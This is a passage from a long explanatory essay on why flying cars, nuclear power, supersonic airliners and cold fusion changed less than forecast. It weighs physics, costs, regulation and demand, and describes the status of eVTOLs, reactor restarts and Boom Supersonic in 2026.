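| Rotor area (m²) | Width if it is a single rotor (m) | Air speed through the rotor (m/s) | Ideal hover power (kW) |
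|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 32 | 310 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 20 | 196 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 10 | 98 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 6 | 62 |

The machine in the last row is close to a light helicopter, which hovers fairly efficiently but doesn't fit in a garage. The one in the first row would fit on a road, but it needs an engine as powerful as a sports car's and blows air downwards at hurricane speed. Small rotors also tend to be loud, because they have to spin fast to move enough air. The engines must be extremely reliable as well as powerful, which is expensive, because a hovering machine can't coast to a stop at the roadside when one fails.

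Hovering also limits range, especially on batteries. Five minutes of hovering at 280 kilowatts uses about 23 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a complete battery pack, storing that energy takes about 117 kilograms of battery, over a tenth of the machine's mass.

Wings greatly reduce the power an aircraft needs once it is moving. An aircraft whose wings produce ten times as much lift as drag would need about 55 kilowatts to carry 1,000 kilograms at 200 kilometres per hour, ignoring propeller losses. It would use two to three times as much energy per kilometre as the car, at twice the speed. An aircraft that hovers only briefly at each end of a trip is therefore practical if someone will pay for engines or motors several times more powerful than cruising requires.

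### Hall's case that society stopped it

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that engineers could have delivered the flying car decades ago. He points to the autogyros of the 1930s, aircraft with a free-spinning rotor that could land in a very small space without needing enough power to hover. In 1936 a pilot landed a roadable autogyro in a small park in central Washington and drove it down the street. Hall believes engineers would have kept improving such machines if society had let them.

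He first blames the combination of regulation and lawsuits. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Over those years the cost of defending and insuring against accident claims rose steeply, and Cessna, the best-known maker, stopped building small piston-engined aircraft. An industry that sells so few aircraft can't spread its development costs or learn much from production.

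Hall's second explanation is that growth in energy use ended. He calculates that the energy available to civilisation had grown by about 7 percent a year since the first steam engines, partly because each person used more. In the United States, energy use per person levelled off in the 1970s. Hall checked the predictions of mid-century science fiction and found that those needing a lot of energy had mostly failed, while those about computing and communication had often come true. He blames cultural hostility to energy, especially nuclear power, rather than a shortage of fuel.

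The hover figures give this second argument some support. Suppose a commuter flies the 1,000-kilogram winged machine 25 kilometres each way, hovering for a minute at every take-off and landing. An engine that turns 30 percent of its fuel's energy into work would burn roughly 100 kilowatt-hours of fuel a day, against about 20 for a car. Averaged over the day, the difference is more than 3 kilowatts, while an American's total energy use averages about 10. A nation of flying commuters would need considerably more energy per person than Americans use today.

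The dates fit Hall's theory badly, though. The Airphibian failed in the early 1950s, and Taylor couldn't find 500 buyers for the Aerocar. Both failures came while energy use per person was still rising, well before small-aircraft sales collapsed, and regulators had approved both vehicles. Hall's causes may explain why nobody built a much better successor in the 1980s, but they can't explain why the first generation didn't sell.

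A 1994 law also provided a rough test of the liability argument by barring most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, which suggests that lawsuits had done damage, but American deliveries never returned to a quarter of their 1978 level. Hall's defenders can answer that the law did not reduce the cost of certification and came after the industry had lost a generation of customers. Even so, something other than liability must also have kept people away from small aircraft after 1994.

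One reason is that flying is difficult and dangerous. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of training, usually takes more, and must then keep in practice and stay on the ground in bad weather. American private and other non-airline flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. Road deaths run at a little over one per 100 million miles, or roughly one per 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Small aircraft are therefore something like 25 or 30 times as deadly as cars by the hour, and several times as deadly by the mile. Automatic controls might reduce the risk, but nobody had adequate ones in the decades when Hall thinks the flying car should have arrived.

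A driver who takes off from a suburban street gets a faster journey but exposes every neighbour to the noise of a small helicopter. A town could reasonably ban flying cars for that reason alone.

Flying cars also had to compete with transport that was improving quickly. The United States began building its interstate motorways in 1956, and jet airliners entered service there two years later. Motorways made short trips faster in a car people already owned, and airlines covered long trips at several times the Airphibian's speed. Flying cars were left with journeys of a few hundred kilometres, and only for people who could afford an aircraft and had learned to fly it. This competition and the poor compromise between car and aircraft explain the failure of the 1950s better than Hall's theory does. His theory is more convincing as an account of why private flying in general shrank later.

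### Electric air taxis in late 2026

Several companies are now trying to sell short flights in electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, known as eVTOLs. The passenger doesn't need a licence, and electric motors make it easy to spread the lift across several rotors. Two Californian companies, Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, lead the American effort. Both aimed to start commercial flights in 2025 but now expect to carry their first American passengers in 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026).

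Joby's target for starting commercial flights slipped shortly before it was due. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* described the company as having only "a finite amount of work" left before official test flights could begin. In November 2026, Joby's finance chief put the commercial launch in 2027, although the company's regulatory filing that quarter still listed 2026 as the year it would carry its first passengers.

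The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, must approve an aircraft's design before a company can use it for routine service. Joby expects the agency's pilots to start training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027 and then to begin the test flights that count towards approval. These flights typically take six to 18 months, so if they started in mid-2027 they would finish between the end of that year and the end of 2028. Joby has given no date for the approval itself (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). It hopes to carry paying passengers before approval under a government pilot programme, but only once the FAA's test flights are well under way.

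Archer is further behind than Joby. As of early November, its aircraft, Midnight, had not switched from hovering to flying on its wings with a pilot aboard, which Joby's aircraft had done in April 2025. The permit Archer received that month allows only demonstration flights from ordinary runways.

Dubai may be first to open a service with Joby's aircraft. *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) reports that the city's transport authority is aiming to start in that period with two aircraft. Two landing sites are ready, one near the international airport and one at Dubai Marina. *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (Browning, 2026) says the flight should take under 10 minutes, compared with about 35 by road. Passengers who spend 15 minutes getting to the site and boarding would lose more than half of that saving. The local regulator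 still has to approve the aircraft, but could do so before the FAA.

The Chinese company EHang has come closest to a public service, with a pilotless two-seater that already holds every certificate it needs. EHang planned to begin selling tickets in March 2026, but 凤凰网's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026) found in July that it had not started. In August its chief executive said that Chinese regulators had become more cautious after a serious accident in June, which involved a piloted light aeroplane and had nothing to do with EHang's aircraft. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Hall's complaint about regulation does fit this case, at least by the company's account.

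For now, EHang flies invited guests on sightseeing loops from a park in Hefei. A company executive said it had made over 5,000 such flights there by September (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). A month earlier, *活力中国调研行* (大皖新闻, 2026) reported just over 3,000 for Hefei and a second city combined, so the number is uncertain. The aircraft has no wings and relies on 16 rotors for lift. Its stated range is 30 kilometres and its top speed is 130 kilometres per hour, so it can fly for about 14 minutes at full speed.

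None of these services has begun selling tickets to the public, so they have no market fares to compare with taxi fares. If they open in 2027, they will fulfil a much smaller forecast than the old one. Ford expected a vehicle that could drive as well as fly, and the experts of 1926 expected people to fly their own machines. An air taxi cannot drive on roads, its passengers don't own it, and it travels only between prepared sites. It is closer to a quieter helicopter service. Joby already owns a helicopter service in New York and wants to add its new aircraft to it. The Dubai Marina site has room for 84,000 passengers a year, or about 230 a day, in a city whose main airport handles more than 90 million a year.

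## Why did nuclear power and supersonic airliners change less than promised?

Flying cars stalled because hardly anyone bought the first ones. Nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners got much further, but neither had the wide effects that officials forecast. Reactors began supplying electricity in the mid-1950s, about when physicists had expected. Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, carried its first paying passengers in January 1976, several years late but with the performance its engineers had promised.

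### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that he expected their children to have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines, much longer lives, and fast, safe air travel. Critics of nuclear power have quoted the electricity prediction ever since. The industry's defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, which he championed but could not mention because the research was secret.

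Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concludes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in ordinary reactors. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and his staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the reactor programme. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close at hand. In August 1955, the same month that Bhabha predicted fusion power within two decades, Strauss called fusion a "very" long-range prospect.

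But Strauss told his audience that he was speaking personally, and the electricity industry disowned the phrase. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for power stations and the wires to their homes. Strauss also gave no price and no date more exact than a generation, so his remark is poor evidence of what experts expected.

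### A forecast ten times too high

The official forecasts of the 1970s are a better test, because they contain numbers and dates. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) gives the estimates of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) alongside those of Strauss's old commission. The estimates are of capacity in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large reactor.

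| Source | World nuclear capacity in 2000 (GW) |
|---|---|
| IAEA, most likely | 3,600 |
| IAEA, maximum | 5,300 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, range | 2,450 to 3,950 |
| Actual | 351 |

The IAEA counted 438 operating nuclear plants at the end of 2000, a tenth of its most likely estimate and a seventh of the lowest American estimate.

Goodman and Krymm had reasons for their confidence. The number of power reactors had grown from two in 1955 to about 200 in 1975, and the price of oil had just quadrupled. They calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil per unit of electricity, and that the saving would repay a reactor's higher building cost within three or four years. They listed finance, licensing and public attitudes as constraints, and had lowered their estimate below what fuel prices alone would justify. They also thought their forecast would barely change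 if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

Part of their error was overestimating how much electric capacity of any kind the world would have. They expected nuclear power to make up close to 40 percent of it, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,500 GW. Forty percent of that would have been 1,400 GW, four times the nuclear capacity that existed. Their nuclear forecast was therefore ten times too high because they overestimated total capacity by a factor of about 2.6 and nuclear power's share by a factor of about four.

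According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, models from the early 1970s drastically overstated how much energy Americans would use in 2000 because they extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not account for later price shocks and energy savings. The IAEA (1989) blamed slower growth in electricity use for cancelled and delayed nuclear plants.

Forecasters revised their figures, but not fast enough. In *Estimates of Future Demand for Uranium and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Services*, Krymm and Woite compared successive estimates of nuclear capacity outside the centrally planned economies. The forecast for 2000 fell from between 2,000 and 2,500 GW in 1975 to between 1,500 and 1,800 GW a year later. Forecasts of American capacity in 1980 had earlier risen, from 40 GW in a 1962 estimate to 151 GW in a 1971 one. The United States reached about 52 GW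 in 1980, which was closer to the 1962 forecast than to the one made after nine more years of building reactors.

Nuclear reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), but their share of the world's supply had fallen to 9 percent, from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, because other sources grew faster. Capacity stood at 400 GW, little more than in 2000. The share varies widely between countries. France got 76 percent of its electricity from reactors in 2000, so nuclear power did transform the supply there, though it did not change the price in the way Strauss had imagined.

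### What reactors cost to build

Since fuel is cheap, the price of nuclear electricity depends mostly on the cost of building the plant. Researchers usually compare overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the builders had finished in a single night. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that the steep rise in American costs was an outlier, and that costs rose much more gently in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

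*Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) later added China. The table combines its estimates for three countries with the Korean result.

| Country | Trend in overnight cost | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | Plants of the same period differed widely |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | Researchers dispute the official accounts |
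| South Korea | Continuous fall | Figures come from the utility, unaudited |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then roughly flat | Few independently verified figures |

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler criticised the seven-country study, arguing that South Korea was the only country in it with falling costs in the modern era, and that the early American reactors whose costs fell were too small and too different to be informative. They also put French overnight costs at €83 billion rather than €73 billion, because the official audit had left out some engineering, labour and start-up costs. They complained that nobody could check the study's data. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group behind the study, now offers the data for download, but that doesn't mean the Korean figures have been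 audited.

Their objection to overnight costs is the most important, because delay adds interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which its owner borrows and spends evenly during construction at 7 percent interest. If construction takes five years, the owner owes about $6.0 billion on opening day. If it takes 14 years, the debt is about $8.5 billion, even though the overnight cost is the same.

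Even allowing for doubtful cost figures, the Asian record is reasonable evidence that reactor costs need not rise, since builders in China typically finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. But costs rose in most countries that built reactors, and a forecaster in 1975 had no good reason to assume that most countries would avoid rising costs.

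### Why American costs rose

The worst American cases were the reactors under construction in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Some took 13 to 17 years to build and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the American Enterprise Institute. New safety rules contributed, because builders had to redo finished work, but how companies managed their projects must also have mattered. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was under construction at the same time and subject to the same rules, yet it took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute.

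Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first checked whether frequent design changes had hidden savings from repetition. For all four standard American designs with enough plants to judge, costs rose as companies built more plants, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Across the industry, costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Plants of the same standard design had the same type of reactor but differed in other ways, so these results do not show that true standardisation would fail.

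They next divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 percent of the cost increase, although the reactor itself stayed the same. According to the government's cost database, the causes were a mix of increasing regulation, design changes during construction, rework, inspections and low morale.

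Work on site also slowed. In a survey of six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools, or because crews got in each other's way. At Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the two American projects begun after the long pause, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Vogtle's two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their total cost was roughly $35 billion, against an initial estimate of $14 billion.

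Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety regulation raised the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, another 30 percent to changes in design and engineering practice, and most of the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons. The 30 percent for safety is better read as a minimum, because safety goals also influenced the new designs. The newer containment, for example, has a steel shell five times as thick, partly so that air can cool it without pumps. The building accounts for only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of the plant.

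Slower demand explains the timing of the American collapse better than any of these. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of cancellations came before Three Mile Island. A utility that no longer expected its sales to double every decade had little use for a half-built reactor, whatever the regulator required. Rising costs explain why companies ordered so few replacements later. The two causes also reinforced each other, because a utility short of customers had reason to build slowly, and building slowly added to interest costs.

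### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Demand is now growing again in the United States, partly because of data centres for AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in nuclear power to supply theirs. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, and Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa.

These are two of the three closed plants that owners are restarting. In *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, Larson (2026) presents the restarts as evidence of how fast regulators can move. The third plant, Palisades in Michigan, is the furthest along. Its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. By 30 November the reactor was fuelled and in cold shutdown, a stage before restart (World Nuclear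 News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026).

Most new projects are at the permitting and financing stage. In June the US Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for parts that take a long time to make, enough for up to ten AP1000s, the reactor type at Vogtle (World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026)). In October the Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion agreement to build six AP1000s and two South Korean reactors, without settling where to build them (World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026)). These eight reactors would add about 9.5 GW, or 2.4 percent of present world capacity.

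On 9 November, the NRC issued the chemical company Dow a construction permit for the Xe-100, a smaller, gas-cooled reactor. Patel (2026), in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*, describes the permit as the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades. POWER Magazine's *Westinghouse, Poland Begin Long-Lead Item Procurement for Country's First Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that Poland has also asked Westinghouse, the maker of the AP1000, to start buying parts for the country's first nuclear plant.

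Most actual construction is elsewhere. Of the eleven reactors started in 2025, nine were in China and two in Russia. More than 30 countries have pledged to triple world capacity by 2050, which the World Nuclear Association calculates would require about six times as many construction starts a year by the mid-2030s. The association's members would profit from the expansion, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

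### The market for supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners promised less change than nuclear power did, but fell further short. In the 1960s the FAA expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Forecasts for Concorde, which was smaller and due earlier, ran as high as 350 aircraft, and airlines took options on more than 70.

The American aircraft never flew. Boeing won the government's competition in 1966 with a design to carry about 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Its swinging wings proved too heavy, so Boeing started again with a fixed wing. In March 1971 the Senate refused to pay for further work, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 flew before Concorde but carried passengers for only about seven months.

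Britain and France built 20 Concordes, and 14 entered airline service. Their national airlines, British Airways and Air France, ordered nine and took the other five for token sums when no other buyer appeared. The two governments never recovered the development costs. Concorde crossed from London to New York in about three and a half hours instead of seven, as its designers had intended. British Airways' Concordes carried about 2.5 million people in 27 years, roughly as many as the world's airlines carried in half a day by 2003.

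### Fuel and noise

Concorde burned between three and four times as much fuel per seat as an early Boeing 747 over the same distance. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Shock waves add drag above the speed of sound, so Concorde's ratio was only about 7 in cruise, against about 17 for the 747. Concorde also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at take-off, twice as much as the 747. It therefore needed about five times as much thrust per seat, but the difference in fuel use was smaller because its engines were unusually efficient at high speed.

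Noise ruled out most routes for supersonic airliners. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so a Concorde crossing a continent would have startled people all along a strip some 80 kilometres wide. The FAA tested public tolerance in 1964 by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the agency banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

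Concorde could fly below the speed of sound over land, but then it burned extra fuel for no advantage. It also lacked the range to cross the Pacific nonstop. That left the North Atlantic as the only large market of rich travellers within reach.

Concorde lost its two most important American customers before the oil shock that its supporters sometimes blame for its failure. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, nine months before the shock began and three months before the overland ban took effect. They had already compared Concorde with the 747, which carried more than three times as many people. The rise in oil prices that made nuclear power look so promising in 1975 made Concorde's already bad business worse. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people, and the two airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003 as passenger numbers fell and maintenance costs rose.

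### The attempt to bring them back

President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace the speed limit with a noise limit. The agency still had to change the regulation, and it had not issued a final rule when the 180 days ran out in December 2025. Trump also set a June 2027 deadline for a permanent noise standard. NASA's X-59, an experimental jet with a long nose that should soften the sonic boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025.

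Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, wants to avoid sonic booms on the ground by flying only slightly faster than sound over land. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, and this difference bends a weak shock upwards before it reaches the ground. The company's small test aircraft, XB-1, passed the speed of sound in January 2025 without an audible boom on the ground.

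The method limits how much time passengers would save. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground and 295 at cruising height, so in still air an aircraft can fly at only about Mach 1.15 before its sonic boom reaches the ground. That is about a third faster than an ordinary jet and would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. Over the sea, Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7.

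When United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15 of Boom's Overture supersonic airliners, Boom planned to complete the first in 2025, fly it in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. It missed the 2025 date. In December 2025 the company raised $300 million to build gas turbines for data centres, using technology from the engine it is developing for Overture, and said the profits would help pay for the airliner. This suggests that buyers currently want electricity more urgently than faster flights.

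### From a working machine to a changed world

A working machine shows that a technology is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that enough people will pay its full cost or that those who bear its risks and noise will permit it. Before Concorde carried its first passenger, airlines had cancelled their options and the FAA had issued its ban, which provided evidence on both points that the successful test flights did not.

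Nuclear power's shortfall was harder to foresee, because reactors had also succeeded commercially. By 1975 utilities had bought hundreds, and Goodman and Krymm were extrapolating from twenty years of rapid growth. The warning sign was that plants in the United States were becoming more expensive and slower to build while orders were still rising. Even so, the outcome depended on the country, and reactors did come to supply most of France's electricity.

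A technology can have the largest effect without having the most impressive performance. Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over passenger travel within a few years, so it put the 747's cockpit on an upper deck to let freight load through the nose. The slower 747 made long flights cheaper, and Boeing kept building it until 2022.

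## How was cold fusion refuted within months?

Unlike nuclear reactors and Concorde, cold fusion failed at the first stage, proof of principle. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had fused deuterium in a flask at room temperature, about 100 million degrees cooler than a conventional fusion reactor. Within eight months a US government panel had found the evidence unconvincing.

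### The cell and the claim

The apparatus was simple enough for a first-year chemistry student to build. A palladium rod, 10 centimetres long and up to 4 millimetres thick, stood inside a coil of platinum wire. Both sat in a flask of heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. An electric current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, some of which entered the palladium.

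Palladium can absorb a great deal of hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, calculated that compressing deuterium gas to match the effect of the current would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres. They asked whether some nuclei might fuse under these conditions. They reported that their cells gave off more heat than the current could explain. In some runs, the excess was over 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours. They thought it "inconceivable" that anything but a nuclear process was responsible.

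The argument that palladium squeezed deuterium atoms close enough to fuse was weak. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report by the government's Energy Research Advisory Board, put the actual pressure at about 15,000 atmospheres. Deuterium atoms in palladium sit at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice their distance in a molecule of deuterium gas, and even a mass of that gas as heavy as the Sun would produce only about one fusion a year. But theory alone couldn't refute the claim, because Fleischmann and Pons attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process.

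### From Salt Lake City to Baltimore

Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was studying a much weaker effect, and Pons and Fleischmann had agreed with him that both teams would send their papers to *Nature* on 24 March. The University of Utah held its press conference the day before. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, Pons and Fleischmann later withdrew their *Nature* paper, saying they were too busy to supply the details the editor wanted.

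Other laboratories started work within hours. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) recounts that two young chemists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) bought a $60 bottle of heavy water on 24 March and guessed wrongly at the other ingredients. Researchers elsewhere estimated the size of the flask from newspaper photographs.

Several early announcements were favourable. On 11 April a group at Texas A&M University reported 20 to 80 percent excess energy, a result it retracted in June when members of the government panel visited. A team at Georgia Tech claimed neutrons, then found that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Negative results took longer to announce, because a team that saw nothing had to check whether it had copied the recipe correctly. Caltech's chemists kept building new cells for weeks as new rumours about the recipe reached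 them, and cast their own palladium because of one that turned out to be false.

On 12 April the audience at an American Chemical Society meeting gave Pons an ovation. Two weeks later the University of Utah's president, Chase Peterson, suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million towards a cold fusion institute.

Opinion turned against cold fusion at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, where about 40 speakers discussed it on the evenings of 1 and 2 May. Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, blamed the affair on the "incompetence" and perhaps delusion of Pons and Fleischmann. His colleague Nathan Lewis then reported that Caltech had found no heat or radiation, and he listed likely errors in the Utah measurements. About a week later, at a meeting of electrochemists in Los Angeles, Pons and Fleischmann said they had lost confidence in their neutron data but stood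 by their heat measurements, according to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*.

The panel circulated a sceptical draft in July, and the Energy Research Advisory Board, which advised the Department of Energy, approved the final report on 8 November. By then American laboratories had spent tens of millions of dollars investigating cold fusion.

### What one watt of fusion would do

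The decisive check needs only arithmetic. Two deuterium nuclei fuse in two main ways, about equally often. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Since a watt is one joule per second, one watt requires

1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second,

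or 1.7 trillion. Half of them release a neutron, so every watt of heat comes with about 860 billion neutrons a second.

At that rate, an unshielded person standing a metre away would pass an American radiation worker's annual limit in about 20 seconds and could receive a fatal dose within a few hours. The water around the cell would stop some of the neutrons, but Pons and Fleischmann claimed to have produced more than a watt for days, and neither fell ill. Charles Barnes, a Caltech physicist, pointed out that such a cell would have set off his laboratory's radiation alarms instantly.

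The original paper already showed the mismatch between heat and neutrons. Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess heat from a rod 4 millimetres thick at a moderate current. Known fusion reactions producing that much heat would release 1.5 trillion neutrons a second. They estimated 40,000 from a rod of the same size at the same current, nearly 40 million times too few. The panel put the shortfall at a factor of a billion, which better fits the largest heat outputs Fleischmann and Pons reported. The two men saw the discrepancy themselves and proposed an unknown process to explain it.

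Even those 40,000 neutrons were doubtful. The chemists' main evidence for them was a peak in the gamma-ray spectrum recorded above the water bath. Hydrogen in the water should capture neutrons and emit gamma rays of 2.22 MeV. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the gamma rays from a real neutron source in water and found that the Utah peak was narrower than that type of detector can produce. A published correction also cut the vertical scale of the Utah graph from 25,000 counts to 1,000. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel concluded that the peak was an artefact of the equipment. Physicists from Pons's own university then monitored working cells in his laboratory. They found no neutrons above background in 67 hours and no gamma rays from fusion in over 800 hours.

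Defenders suggested that fusion in palladium might proceed differently, without making neutrons. But even if every reaction produced tritium, the fast tritium nuclei would strike other deuterium and release an easily detectable 100 million or so neutrons a second per watt. A third reaction produces helium-4 and a gamma ray, but it is normally about ten million times rarer than the others. To account for the heat, its rate relative to the others would have to rise more than ten-trillion-fold, and its energy would have to pass into the metal without any detectable radiation. It would also leave helium behind, but Caltech and the British laboratory at Harwell melted used electrodes and found none. Their methods were sensitive enough to detect less than a thousandth of the helium that one watt of ordinary deuterium fusion would produce in an hour.

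### Where the extra heat came from

The missing neutrons rule out ordinary deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but not an unknown process that emits nothing. That possibility depends on whether there was any extra heat. Experimenters calculated any extra heat by measuring how much warmer the cell was than the surrounding bath, converting the difference into watts, and subtracting the heat they expected from the current.

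Part of the electrical energy leaves an open cell with the gas. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, so it receives 5 watts. Splitting the heavy water takes about 1.53 of the 5 volts, so the gas should carry away 1.53 watts and leave 3.47 as heat. If a fifth of the deuterium and oxygen recombines inside the cell, it releases 0.31 watts that the experimenter assumed had left with the gas. The cell then appears to produce excess heat equal to 6 percent of the input power. The groups that confirmed the Utah result mostly reported an excess of between 2 and 30 percent.

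Fleischmann and Pons said they had ruled out recombination because they had to add as much heavy water as the cells would lose if all the gas escaped. But in seven of their nine cells, the excess heat was no larger than the correction for escaping gas, which left little margin for error. Most researchers who removed the need for this correction by sealing their cells and recombining all the gas found no excess heat.

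Converting temperature into watts was another source of error. The usual calibration tended to overestimate the heat, and the panel calculated that an error of a few percent would invalidate nearly every positive report. Researchers at Caltech also found that the temperature varied within a copy of the Utah cell, which relied on rising bubbles to stir its liquid.

Fleischmann and Pons calculated their most impressive numbers rather than measuring them directly. They got the 26.8 watts at the top of the Utah table by scaling up the result from a rod 1.25 centimetres long to a length of 10 centimetres. They calculated the largest ratios of heat to input power for a cell running at 0.5 volts, although the real cells ran at between 3 and 10. They disclosed both steps in notes to their tables, but newspaper readers had no way of knowing about them.

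### Caltech's experiments and their critics

At Caltech, chemists who understood the cells worked with physicists who studied the reactions inside stars. The physicists had two kinds of gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's, with twelve counting tubes buried in a ton of shielding. The chemists tried palladium wire, rods and castings, including metal from the supply used by a Texas A&M group that had reported heat. They ran matching control cells and stirred the cells in which they measured heat. One set ran for more than 450 hours, with some cells in the radiation detectors while they measured heat in identical ones.

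The team had its own false alarms. A Geiger counter picked up the radium in a chemist's watch, a faulty connector produced a signal that looked like a burst of neutrons, and a dying thermometer battery made a cell seem to run hot. After the team traced these errors, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989) reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium.

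Supporters of cold fusion still dispute the heat measurements. New Energy Times, a website sympathetic to the field, quotes the electrochemist Michael McKubre accusing Lewis of adjusting his calibration every day so that the excess always came out as zero. Melvin Miles, a US Navy chemist, reanalysed Caltech's data and calculated an excess that grew to 0.076 watts after 161 hours. In 1989 the panel had listed Miles's own group among those that found no excess heat, but he later reported excess heat from his cells.

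If McKubre has described the method correctly, it could hide a small, steady source of heat. But recalibrating can be legitimate, because a cell loses heat at a different rate as its liquid level changes. A calibration error also couldn't have hidden the radiation. At 0.076 watts, deuterium fusion would release about 65 billion neutrons a second, and Caltech's physicists were looking for a few extra counts. The criticism therefore matters only if the heat came from an unknown process that releases no neutrons. The panel's table of published and submitted results also lists 13 groups, including Caltech, that found no excess heat and five that found some.

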